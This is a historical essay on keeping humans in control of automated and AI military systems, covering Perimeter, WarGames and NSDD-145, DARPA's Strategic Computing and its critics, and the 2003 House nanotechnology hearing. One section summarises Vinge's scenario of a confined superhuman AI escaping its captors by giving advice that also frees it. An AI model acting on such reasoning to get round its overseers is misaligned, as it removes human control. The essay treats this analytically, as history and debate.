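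The Soviet Union was also building a real system that resembled Kahn's idea. Western writers call Perimeter the "Dead Hand", and most of what they know about it comes from a few former Soviet officers and engineers, especially Valery Yarynich, whom the journalist David Hoffman interviewed for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). By their account it became operational in 1985 and worked as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
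2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shaking of the ground, flashes of light and radiation.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the military leadership.
4. If there have been explosions and the leaders are silent, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decide to act, they launch special rockets that fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

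The machine detects the attack and passes on the authority, but a person still has to decide. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way of making war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to find out whether a warning is false instead of firing at once for fear of losing his missiles. The argument is good if the sensors and communications work, but the system could also mistake an accident and a broken line for a successful attack, and the officers in the bunker would then be the last check. Russian commanders have since said that the system still exists, but outsiders cannot confirm how it works now or whether it still includes those officers.

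### How WarGames combined the two fears

*WarGames* begins with a test in which missile officers receive a launch order they believe is real, and many of them do not turn their keys. The Pentagon responds by replacing the officers in the silos with a computer that has spent years playing war games. A teenager looking for new video games reaches this computer by telephone and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. NORAD's screens show the simulated missiles as if they were real, much as NORAD's real screens had in November 1979, and the officers prepare to retaliate.

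They discover the truth in time, but the computer keeps playing to win and starts searching for the codes that launch real missiles. The boy stops it by making it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. His break-in starts the trouble, but war almost happens because officials have replaced the people in the silos with a machine that cannot tell a game from a war.

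Both parts of the plot came from people who knew the systems. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in a classified 1967 paper that secrets would not be safe on computers that people could reach from many insecure places. The journalist Fred Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that the head of ARPA had shown this paper to the team building its computer network, and that the team asked him not to burden them with security. Years later the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked Ware whether a boy could get into NORAD's computer. Ware told them it was a closed system, but some officer always left a way in so he could work from home at weekends.

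In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker remembers meeting General James Hartinger, the commander of NORAD, who liked the film's message about keeping humans in the loop. Hartinger told him that the Defense Department was always trying to get him to remove them so that the system could move faster, and that there had been false alarms. The exact words are uncertain because Lasker was recalling the conversation decades later. If he remembered the substance correctly, the commander responsible for missile warning understood the danger of removing humans well and thought that his own department was making it worse.

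### From Camp David to a presidential directive

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release, according to the Reagan Library's list of films he saw. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, told MEL Magazine that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said yes and that he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which the boy uses the ring from a drinks can to make a free call from a payphone.

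According to Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan put down his notes at a White House meeting about something else on Wednesday 8 June and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while his listeners tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey promised to find out, and a week later told Reagan, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Kaplan writes that the answer came from Donald Latham, a senior defence official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

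Kaplan is the only source for the exchange with Vessey, the wording of Vessey's answer and Latham's part in it, but there is independent evidence of Reagan's interest in the film. Weinberg confirms that Reagan mentioned it to a group of congressmen, and *The Child Monarch*, Hertzberg's review of Lou Cannon's much earlier biography, says that Reagan could not stop talking about it.

Kaplan's accounts of Reagan's question differ. In Kaplan's interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Reagan asks only whether "something like this" could really happen. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) gives Kaplan's account with a second sentence, in which Reagan asks whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers. If Reagan said only the first, he may have been asking about the whole plot, and his staff narrowed the question to hacking.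 Weinberg's memory supports this reading. He wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that the film stayed with Reagan because Reagan worried about an accidental launch by either side, and that it reinforced his existing views.

Kaplan says that the question set off a series of memos, studies and meetings. One surviving document is a CIA routing sheet dated 7 September 1983, which accompanies an early draft of the new policy, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The sheet records that Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had formed a small group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The sheet calls the decision to include computers a significant and controversial change and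 does not mention the film.

These dates fit Kaplan's story but do not prove it. Officials were revising an old policy, and the NSA had its own reasons to want authority over computers. The film could have started the work or helped a project that the agency already wanted. Only Kaplan's account supports the stronger claim that the film started the work.

### Which warning the directive addressed

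Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984. The published text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), begins with the danger that foreign intelligence services, terrorists and criminals could intercept messages or break into computers. It orders departments to protect classified information and other sensitive government data, and to encourage private companies to protect theirs. It creates a steering group under the president's national security adviser, makes the defence secretary responsible for carrying out the policy, and names the director of the NSA as its national manager.

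The directive addressed the first warning. It defines security as protection against interception, unauthorised access and similar "technical intelligence threats", as well as making sure that information is authentic. The released text does not mention missile launch, false alarms or the approval of a machine's actions by a person. One passage, paragraph 12, is missing from that text. It probably concerned foreign purchases and leases of property that could threaten the security of American communications, because that is the subject of paragraph 12 in an undated draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*.

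The directive can be defended as a response to the danger in the film, since better security would have stopped the boy's telephone call from starting the crisis. But keeping intruders out does not help if a machine's own data or instructions are wrong. No intruder caused the alarms of 1979 and 1980, and Colossus was so secure that even its makers could not get in.

There was also a reasonable case for leaving launch authority out. American missiles still needed people to fire them, and Brown had assured Carter that human judgement would catch the computers' mistakes. Officials may have thought the second warning described something they had no intention of doing, whereas break-ins were already possible. Secret orders about launch procedures may also exist. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, told MEL Magazine that the government put more humans in the loop after Reagan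 saw the film, but he cited no order to that effect, and NSDD-145 made no such change.

By the four tests, Reagan heard the film's warning, took it seriously and acted. If Weinberg is right, he also understood that a war might start by accident. But his answer to that danger was the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield he had announced in March 1983, before the film came out. The shield would have to find and destroy missiles within minutes, which would leave people less time to check the computers' output. Also in 1983, DARPA was planning computers that would help officers manage battles.

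In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) applied NSDD-145 to federal computers. The NSA's new reach troubled Congressman Jack Brooks, whom Kaplan credits with the law that took away the agency's power over civilian systems. Legislators also watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on computer crime, according to New America, and their first law against hacking grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Both branches of government had responded to the break-in in the film.

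### Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launch

The United States publicly answered the second warning in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise that summer in a paper for the review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

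"Informing" is the most important word in the American promise, because it means a person must also be involved in deciding whether a warning is real. In 1979 and 1980 the computers gave people false information but did not try to launch anything, so a promise that covered only the final order would have been no help.

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had made this commitment jointly with the United States, and it rejected the kind of computer control shown in *WarGames* and *Colossus*. But the statement was narrower than the American review because it covered only the decision itself. If an AI system combined satellite and radar data, wrongly reported an attack with 99 per cent confidence and recommended a response, a president with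 six minutes to decide could approve it without breaking the commitment, because a human would still have made the decision.

American commanders want to use AI to support nuclear decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that it would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. Two months later, Congress said in the annual defence law that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

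By October 2026 no treaty had turned these promises into obligations that other countries could check. A future American administration can replace the 2022 review, and the Lima statement has no procedure for inspection. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, took part in neither. Checking would be difficult even for willing governments. Inspectors can count missiles from outside a silo, but to learn how a country's computers produce a warning, they would need access to its most secret software. Officers in 1979 and 1980 had time to decide and a second source of evidence that did not depend on the computer giving the warning, but none of the promises sets a minimum time for a decision or requires such evidence.

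## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme and the scientists who objected

While President Reagan's staff were working out how to keep intruders out of military computers, DARPA was planning to give computers a larger role in military decisions. On 28 October 1983 the agency issued a plan for its Strategic Computing programme, which aimed to build machines that could see, understand speech, reason and act on a battlefield. The programme cost over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to Salisbury (2020) in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*.

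A group of computer scientists objected that the machines would be least reliable in the situations for which DARPA most wanted them. Unlike Wiener, who had addressed his warning to the public and other scientists, they criticised a particular funded programme, which gave officials a specific objection to answer.

### A plan that Congress would pay for

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to pay for a broad base of technology, from faster chips to better software, and let uses emerge. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think he could persuade Washington to fund that. According to the Good Science Project, Cooper centred the proposal on three military systems so that politicians without technical training could see what they were buying. Congress had also made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, as Salisbury explains, and DARPA rewrote its first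 draft to include them. It also helped that Japan had announced its own intelligent-computer programme in 1982 and that many Americans feared falling behind.

DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), projected spending of about $600 million in the first five years. Many of the agency's hopes depended on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. One rule might be that a pilot should shut down an engine if it is overheating and its oil pressure is falling. A program with thousands of such rules can combine them to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down.

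The Army's demonstration was an autonomous land vehicle. DARPA imagined a scout that could drive up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, find its own way round obstacles, identify targets and report back. It estimated that navigation alone would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied at most 100 a second. An experimental university robot needed 15 minutes of computing for each metre it moved down a corridor.

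For the Air Force, DARPA proposed a Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems that would talk to a fighter pilot, take over routine chores and spot faults before the pilot could. Each Associate would learn its own pilot's preferences and automatically pass some of what it learned to the others.

The Navy's battle-management system was for the commander of an aircraft carrier and its escorts. It would work as follows:

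1. The system collects reports about enemy and friendly forces and suggests what the enemy may intend.
2. It generates several courses of action and simulates the likely outcome of each.
3. It compares the outcomes by criteria such as protecting the commander's own forces, damaging the enemy and obeying the rules of engagement, and explains its ranking.
4. The commander chooses one.
5. The system writes the orders, sends them out and watches for signs that the plan is going wrong.
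6. After each phase of the battle, it modifies its own rules in the light of what happened.

The commander is the human in the loop at the fourth step, but the commander's choice depends on the three steps before it. If the Navy system's criteria or simulation omitted something important, as the scoring in Wiener's war game omitted cities, the commander would be choosing from a misleading list. The explanations might help a commander who had an hour to question them. The last step adds another problem, because by the second day of a battle the system would be using rules that nobody had tested.

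### Faster wars and a confused radar

DARPA argued that computers had spread to every level of military organisation because improvements in weapons "have increased the rate at which battles unfold". But battles were also becoming harder to predict, and the computers of the day handled unexpected events poorly.

DARPA gave an example from a recent conflict in which one side had a radar that automatically tracked aircraft. The other side owned the same radar and worked out how to beat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar aimed at the middle of the group, jittered and lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could apply it. Engineers took several days to recreate the problem at home, write and test a new program, and fly it out to the radar sites.

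DARPA concluded from this that the armed forces needed computers that could adapt. It gave the extreme case of defence against nuclear missiles, which would require such fast reactions that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". It added that the factors affecting decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. DARPA therefore expected people to rely most heavily on machines in circumstances that it had described as hard for machines.

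The plan also records that commanders were particularly concerned about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war, when the rules of engagement may change quickly. This was a sensible worry, because a vehicle allowed to fire at anything crossing a line in wartime might start a war if it did so while the countries were still at peace. DARPA mentioned the concern in a single sentence and went on to the need for better computers.

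None of the plan's seven chapters has a section on what would happen if an intelligent machine made a disastrous decision, or on how people would regain control of it. DARPA did expect some components to fail in any machine that had a great many, and it wanted the computers that control vehicles to have spare capacity in case of failure. But the radar had no broken parts when it lost the four aircraft.

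The planned tests had a similar gap. DARPA meant to judge the Pilot's Associate by comparing pilots' performance in mock combat with and without it. This is a fair way to measure whether a system helps on average, but it could easily miss a rare and terrible error. If the Associate improved 999 flights and on the thousandth advised the pilot to shoot down an airliner, a trial of 200 flights would probably record a success.

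The omission has an innocent explanation, which is that DARPA had to sell the programme. Salisbury warns that people seeking money for big projects have to do this, and that DARPA was competing with other expensive programmes, including Reagan's missile shield. The published plan is therefore poor evidence of everything DARPA knew, though it is good evidence of what legislators were told when they decided to pay. It did not mention that an intelligent weapon might be dangerous to its owners.

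### What the Defense Science Board discussed

In January 1983, before DARPA had finished its plan, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Richard DeLauer, set up a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the department. The biologist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg chaired it. The task force's report, *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (December 1984), named seven promising uses for machine intelligence, including battle management, autonomous vehicles and defence against ballistic missiles, and called DARPA's choice of three demonstrations "absolutely right".

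Lederberg wrote in his summary that members could not agree on how soon the machines would work or how useful autonomous vehicles would be in combat, and that some feared over-optimism would distort what the Pentagon bought in the next decade. He also contrasted a laboratory demonstration, which might have 100 rules and a day to respond, with a life-or-death application, which might have 10,000 rules and one second. He added drily that writing the rules involved nothing more than a full understanding of the human behaviour to be copied.

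These are doubts about whether the technology would arrive, much like those that led governments to cut AI research in the 1960s and 1970s. The summary does not discuss what would happen if a machine with one second to respond gave the wrong answer. Some members may have raised the question in the signed appendices where they gave their own views. But the board's chairman recommended that DeLauer read the summary and "at least several" of the appendices, and an official who read only that much could have missed it.

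### The critique by Ornstein, Smith and Suchman

Early criticism of the programme was partly about money. *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books* (Newman, 1984), a message to an online AI discussion group, pointed to an article in which Emma Rothschild of MIT gave the programme as an example of misdirected economic policy.

Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman thought the programme was dangerous as well as wasteful. They belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group formed in the early 1980s by people in the industry who worried about computers in nuclear war. Ornstein had helped to build the computer network that ARPA paid for, so he could not easily be dismissed as an outsider. In a 1984 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted by Salisbury, they wrote that the plan combined "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism,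 and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate" in scientific proposals.

They argued first that any computer system may behave badly in a situation its designers did not foresee, and that AI does not remove this limit. An expert system has rules only for circumstances that somebody has imagined. When something else happens, it may apply whichever rules seem to fit and report the result with the same level of confidence as usual. DARPA described the same weakness, but took the radar's failure as a reason to build a cleverer computer. The critics expected that cleverer tricks would then be used against it.

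People also make mistakes when they are surprised, so this argument does not prove that a human would always do better. The argument is strongest where a person can tell that something makes no sense, as Stanislav Petrov did when a computer reported an attack by only five missiles. Machines can also spread a mistake further than one confused officer can, because a faulty rule in a thousand identical machines may produce the same mistake in all of them at once.

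The critics' second argument was that testing could not make such systems safe. If a system's decision depends on 60 true-or-false conditions, they can combine in about a billion billion ways, and a computer checking a million combinations every second would need more than 36,000 years to finish. Engineers can therefore test only a sample. They also write the simulations, so a simulated battle contains only the surprises they have thought of. A real battle against the Soviet Union would have been the first full test, and nobody could have repeated it after correcting the program.

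Their third argument concerned nuclear war. Faster weapons leave less time to decide, so a government hands more of the decision to computers. If its enemy does the same, both sides can act faster still, and people have even less time. This can happen even if no leader wants machines to run a war. The critics feared that faith in AI would make each step look safe, and DARPA's sentence about missile defence gave them good reason to think the process had begun. They concluded that people should not use AI to make decisions where an error could be devastating.

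This argument describes the pressure on governments better than it predicts what they will do. Officials can refuse to take the next step, as Soviet planners did when they kept human officers in the Perimeter system.

### David Parnas and the missile shield

The dispute soon moved to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which needed the fastest decisions. *Computing, research, and war*, an article written for computer scientists later in the decade, describes the initiative's central task as finding and destroying targets almost instantly "and without human intervention". Jon Jacky's "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute", published in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, explained to general readers why software might be the system's weakest part.

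That same month David Parnas resigned from the panel advising the shield's managers on computing for battle management. Parnas was a leading authority on designing large programs and had consulted for the US Navy for years. He did not object to military research in general. He published his reasons in *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985), arguing that nobody could write the necessary software and have good reason to trust it.

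Part of his argument was that software differs from most other engineering. If a bridge holds a 10-tonne lorry and a 30-tonne lorry, engineers can be fairly sure that it will hold a 20-tonne one. But a program may handle 10 missiles and 30 missiles correctly and fail at 20 because of one misplaced instruction, so engineers can infer much less from a successful test about cases they did not test.

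Parnas argued that large programs become dependable because people use them, find the errors and correct them. The shield's program could not become dependable this way. Its designers would have to guess at missiles and decoys that the Soviet Union would keep secret and could change. They could not test the program realistically, and an attack would be over before anyone could repair a mistake.

Parnas did not think AI would rescue the project. He thought the rules that programmers extract from human experts were incomplete and often inconsistent, and that programs built from them by trial and error were especially hard to trust. For missile defence, there were also no experts to consult, because nobody had ever fought off a large nuclear attack.

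Parnas's argument implied a different catastrophe from the one CPSR feared. A shield that failed would not necessarily start a war, but American leaders who trusted it might take risks they would otherwise avoid. Parnas reasoned that if they did not trust it, they would keep their missiles, while Soviet leaders would have to assume it might work and build more missiles to overwhelm it. The United States would then have paid for an arms race without gaining the protection it wanted.

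### How supporters replied

DARPA had already given its best general answer in the plan, where it argued that expert systems were not "black boxes" because they could explain their reasoning and people could quickly change their rules. If the radar had been an expert system, soldiers in the field might have corrected it in an hour. The agency also thought that better defences against a mass attack would make a major war less likely. Its three demonstrations were fairly cautious, since the vehicle was a scout, the pilot still flew the aircraft and the naval commander still chose which plan to follow.

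These are good answers to the claim that all military AI is reckless, but they do not cover missile defence, where there would be no time to read an explanation or rewrite a rule.

The panel that Parnas had left, often called the Eastport Group, reported at the end of 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers abandoned one enormous central program. It recommended that groups of satellites fight largely independently, so that engineers could test a single group and a failure in one would not disable the rest. This would make each program smaller and easier to check. But if every group used the same rules for telling warheads from decoys, a Soviet decoy that fooled one group would probably fool them all.

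Other supporters said the shield did not need to be perfect. They argued that a defence that stopped most of the missiles might still deter an attack, and that the telephone network worked well despite errors in its software. The deterrence argument has some force, because a Soviet planner could not have known which missiles would get through. The telephone comparison is less convincing, because engineers had corrected that network through years of daily use and had no enemy trying to overwhelm it in half an hour.

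The argument reached the national press. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a retrospective page on his own writings, Jacky recalls attending a 1985 debate at MIT between four prominent computer scientists, which *The New York Times* reported. He calls the Defense Department's replies to criticism of Strategic Computing "blustering" and accuses the computer scientists who defended it of evasion. Jacky was a committed opponent, so his account is weak evidence about the quality of the replies, but it is better evidence that officials had heard the criticism and chose to contest it.

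### What the programme achieved and why it ended

The Pilot's Associate came closest to success. In March 1988, according to the Good Science Project, Lockheed demonstrated a version that dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack. The computing for a 30-minute simulated flight took 180 minutes, roughly what the engineers had expected, and they were counting on faster computers. A second demonstration in November 1989 also went well. The Air Force hoped to have the system flying within a few years, but by about 1991 it was clear this would not happen.

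Research on speech did better. By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon University could recognise 1,000 words as fast as people spoke them, with over 90 per cent accuracy. Salisbury reports that the work on speech and language moved out of the laboratory into military and commercial use. The programme did not produce the general-purpose expert system it had aimed for, and a vision system designed for driving could not be adapted to a factory. These failures support the critics' view that the expert systems of the 1980s broke down outside the conditions their makers had planned for, but they do not show that every later kind of AI would share this weakness to the same degree.

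Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, had thought from the start that general machine intelligence was too ambitious a goal, and he narrowed the programme to particular military uses. Congress then cut the Pentagon's research spending, which cost DARPA $47.5 million, and a law to balance the federal budget brought further cuts. Managers drafted but never released a plan for a second phase, which moved machine intelligence from its own category into "software". After 1988 DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in its annual reports and its testimony to Congress, and a government effort to build faster computers gradually absorbed what was left of the programme.

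Historians have not settled whether to call this a failure. John Alic reviewed the standard history of the programme in *Computer technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He found few civilian products by 2003 but thought "failure" was misleading for a programme with so many different aims. DARPA had commissioned that history, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which describes how a new office director decided to withdraw the agency's support for the book. He reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one.

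In their preface, the historians recall meeting Steven Squires in 1992, when he ran a DARPA computing office. Squires, who had a passion for Isaac Asimov, told them that the world was in a "Seldon crisis". The phrase comes from Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a scientist has planned how civilisation will survive a series of emergencies. The historians understood Squires to mean that he and his colleagues were solving the problems on which a new era depended. He drew on novels in which the planners turn out to be right, rather than on Asimov's many stories about robots whose sensible instructions go wrong.

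There is little sign that the critics changed the programme. Salisbury attributes its decline to slow progress and shrinking budgets. Amarel shared the critics' doubts about feasibility, but he still wanted a vehicle that could take primary responsibility for its task and computers that helped commanders make urgent decisions. Reagan's space-based shield was never deployed either, but the end of the Cold War and the cost of the weapons explain this at least as well as Parnas's argument does.

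The critics had more success within their own profession. *Computing, research, and war* cites CPSR and Parnas as signs of growing concern among computer scientists, and describes a course on military computing that began at the University of California, Irvine, in 1987. One student wrote that they would now "have to think seriously about what I am willing and not willing to do". DARPA's large research programmes on reliable AI came decades later.

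The officials who ran Strategic Computing do well on some of the four tests. They heard the warning, and their own story about the radar shows they could explain how a computer working as designed might fail in battle. They took such failures seriously as an obstacle to winning and spent a great deal of money trying to overcome them. The critics wanted them to consider a different response, committing in advance to leave some decisions to people even if the machines improved, but the 1983 plan contains no such limit.

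## From Bill Joy's essay and a Michael Crichton novel to an act of Congress in 2003

The critics of Strategic Computing never persuaded DARPA to limit what intelligent machines might decide. But in November 2003, the US Congress passed a law requiring government researchers to consider artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The law was about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Legislators discussed dangerous machines in that context partly because of a magazine essay by Bill Joy and a thriller by Michael Crichton. Both took up fears that another novelist had already described at a NASA symposium.

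### Vinge on why a superhuman machine would escape

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he presented an essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", at a NASA-sponsored symposium in Ohio. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this point the singularity because nobody living before it could foresee what greater minds would do. He expected the change to be fast because of what Good had called an intelligence explosion.

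Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. A powerful computer might "wake up", or a large computer network might do so together with its users. People might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

He also explained why he thought people could not keep such a machine locked up. If you were confined to your house and could reach the outside world only through captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, an hour for them would be more than a century for you. You would have time to study them, and sooner or later you could offer helpful advice that also set you free.

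Wiener had worried about a machine that finishes its work before its operators notice a mistake, while Vinge imagined one that uses its speed to outwit them. He assumed that the machine's captors would keep taking its advice, which is easy to accept, since nobody would build such a machine to ignore it. But he also assumed that the machine would want to get out, and he did not show why it would.

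He doubted that governments could prevent any of this, because each advance in automation would bring such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only leave it to someone else. He preferred to use computers to make people themselves more intelligent, although he thought that had its own dangers. NASA printed the essay in the symposium's proceedings, so a government agency had published a clear account of how people might lose control of AI, but this does not mean any decision-maker read it.

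### Joy's fear of machines that copy themselves

Washington found it harder to overlook Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. Joy traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with intelligent machines, and to an early copy of Kurzweil's next book.

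Joy worried most about things that can copy themselves. A nuclear bomb explodes once, and building one takes rare materials and large factories. But if a microscopic machine made a copy of itself every hour, and every copy did the same, there would be about a trillion of them after 40 hours. The engineer Eric Drexler had warned in 1986 that such machines might consume the living world and leave only "grey goo". Joy feared that a small group could start such a disaster with little more than knowledge.

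Real machines would run short of energy and materials, so the doubling could not continue for ever, but Joy's argument only requires it to continue long enough to do terrible damage. Nobody had built a machine that could test whether it would.

Joy treated intelligent robots as a separate danger. People might leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines made better ones. Eventually society would be too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. The argument resembles one Samuel Butler made in 1863, but Joy found it in Kurzweil's book, which quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs. Joy thought the reasoning deserved an answer despite its author. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up research into the most dangerous technologies.

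### The swarm in *Prey*

In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, a company in the Nevada desert builds a swarm of microscopic machines to serve as a flying camera for the Pentagon. Each machine is simple, but together they can fly in formation and learn. Programmers have modelled their software on the way predators hunt, so that the machines will stick to a task. When the swarm cannot hold together in the wind, the Pentagon loses interest, and the company releases some of the machines outdoors, hoping they will evolve a solution. The machines solve the problem, but they also learn to reproduce and to kill.

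Crichton's plot is closer to laboratory cases of misspecified goals than to *R.U.R.* The programmers meant hunting only as a model of persistence, but the swarm actually hunts. The company then makes things worse by letting evolution finish a design that its engineers do not understand. A reader could easily miss this, remember only the black cloud chasing the hero, and conclude that the danger is very small robots.

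### Joy and Crichton before a congressional committee

The House of Representatives' science committee held a hearing on 9 April 2003 about how nanotechnology might affect society. It was considering H.R. 766, a bill to fund nanotechnology research that the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, had introduced with Mike Honda of California. The transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), includes the hearing's charter, a background paper for members. The charter summarised both Joy's essay and *Prey*, and credited the novel with bringing "Bill Joy's concerns to a wider public". It added that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as better suited to science fiction.

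The charter's summary changed Joy's argument slightly. It described his fear as one of "intelligent, self-replicating, nanoscale robots", which combines machines that outthink people with tiny machines that devour everything. Joy had treated these dangers separately, and either could arise without the other. The combined version fits Crichton's swarm better than Joy's essay, and it leaves out the slow handover of decisions to machines.

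The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) stated that warnings by writers such as Crichton, and by scientists, "had spurred Sherman to ask such questions", referring to Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on the committee. The article did not quote Sherman saying so. It also said the committee had specifically asked witnesses about swarms like Crichton's, but the questions printed in the charter are general ones about nanotechnology's "existing and potential applications" and mention neither Crichton's novel nor Joy's essay. Because of this discrepancy, the charter itself is better evidence than the article that the novel reached legislators.

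Boehlert opened the hearing by saying that he did not share the fear of grey goo. Kurzweil, one of the four witnesses, argued in his written statement that Joy had imagined future dangers let loose on "today's unprepared world", whereas defences would improve along with the dangers. People had once feared that computer viruses would destroy computer networks, he wrote, but an unregulated industry had kept them to a nuisance. He also argued that a general ban on nanotechnology would drive the research underground and make it more dangerous. He did accept "fine-grained relinquishment", such as refusing to fund work on making common flu viruses more destructive.

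Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, replied that computer viruses stay inside computer systems, whereas the products of nanotechnology would enter people's bodies and the environment. He wanted researchers to try new materials first on a small scale and in reversible ways. Kurzweil's comparison is weak here because programmers improved their defences by studying one attack after another, which works only if people survive the first one.

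### "The most explosive thing in the universe"

Sherman said he had hours of questions for the witnesses and only five minutes to ask them. He told them that intelligence was "the most explosive thing in the universe", more so than nuclear fusion, because intelligence had given us fusion. He said that less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need for rules to stop the weapons spreading. He also recalled that the Neanderthals met a more intelligent kind of human and did not survive, and wondered whether the next intelligence would be our descendant or our competitor.

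Sherman then asked how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's. Kurzweil said 26, or 2029. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, said 45. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a group concerned with nanotechnology's long-term effects, said 25 to 30 and that she was surprised to hear the question there. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never", and asked why public money should help create a race of "post-humans".

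These figures have little value as forecasts. Sherman had invited the witnesses to shout out a number, and to pick one too distant for anyone to hold them to it, because the committee would forget it within ten years. He had also counted genetic engineering as a possible route to greater-than-human intelligence, so their answers were not about AI alone. *House Science Committee*, a brief summary of the session, reduced the question to when artificial intelligence would surpass human intelligence, which makes the answers look more precise than they were. Still, three witnesses with very different views told legislators that greater-than-human intelligence might be a few decades away, and none called the idea absurd.

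Boehlert then reminded everyone about the lunch, and the next member asked about genetically modified crops.

The committee did examine the other half of Joy's warning closely. David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, wanted to know how the harm would come about before he worried about it. He asked how a tiny machine would copy itself, and why this should be easier than building a large machine that could. Kurzweil pointed to living cells and said that the technology was several generations away. Colvin doubted that it would work at all, because a machine that small would need a power source and several working functions, and would have too few pieces to provide them.

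Nobody asked the equivalent question about intelligence. Sherman's comparison with the Neanderthals explains why a more intelligent species might displace a less intelligent one that competes with it for food and land, but not why a machine, which needs neither, would compete with people. Wiener and Asimov had offered one answer, that a machine may do harm by carrying out a badly chosen instruction, but nobody raised it in the discussion.

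### Colvin's case for studying near-term hazards first

Colvin thought the committee should spend its limited money on dangers that scientists could already measure. Nanoparticles, which are tiny pieces of ordinary materials, can travel almost anywhere in the body. Medical researchers hoped to use this to target cancer cells, but companies were already putting nanoparticles into cosmetics when very little was known about their effects on users. The Hill gave silver as an example. It is fairly harmless in bulk, but silver nanoparticles get inside cells, turn the skin blue and may have other effects that scientists had not yet identified.

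Colvin had evidence that this work would not happen by itself. In 2001 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, invited proposals on the effects of nanotechnology on society, but it received few and funded none. She told the committee that most scientists would rather cure cancer than find out that a new material might cause it.

By contrast, the government's list of technical goals for nanotechnology did not include self-replicating machines, and Colvin reported that most academic researchers saw serious problems with the idea. She would not call such machines impossible, but she thought that people had to consider more possible futures the further ahead they looked, and that fears about the most distant ones could turn the public against useful research.

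Her case is strong for nanoparticles, since people were already putting them on their skin. It is weaker for greater-than-human intelligence, because a hazard that is hard to predict may still need early work. Sherman made this point in an interview with The Hill, arguing that scientists owed the public more notice than in 1939, when Einstein warned Roosevelt six years before the United States used the bomb.

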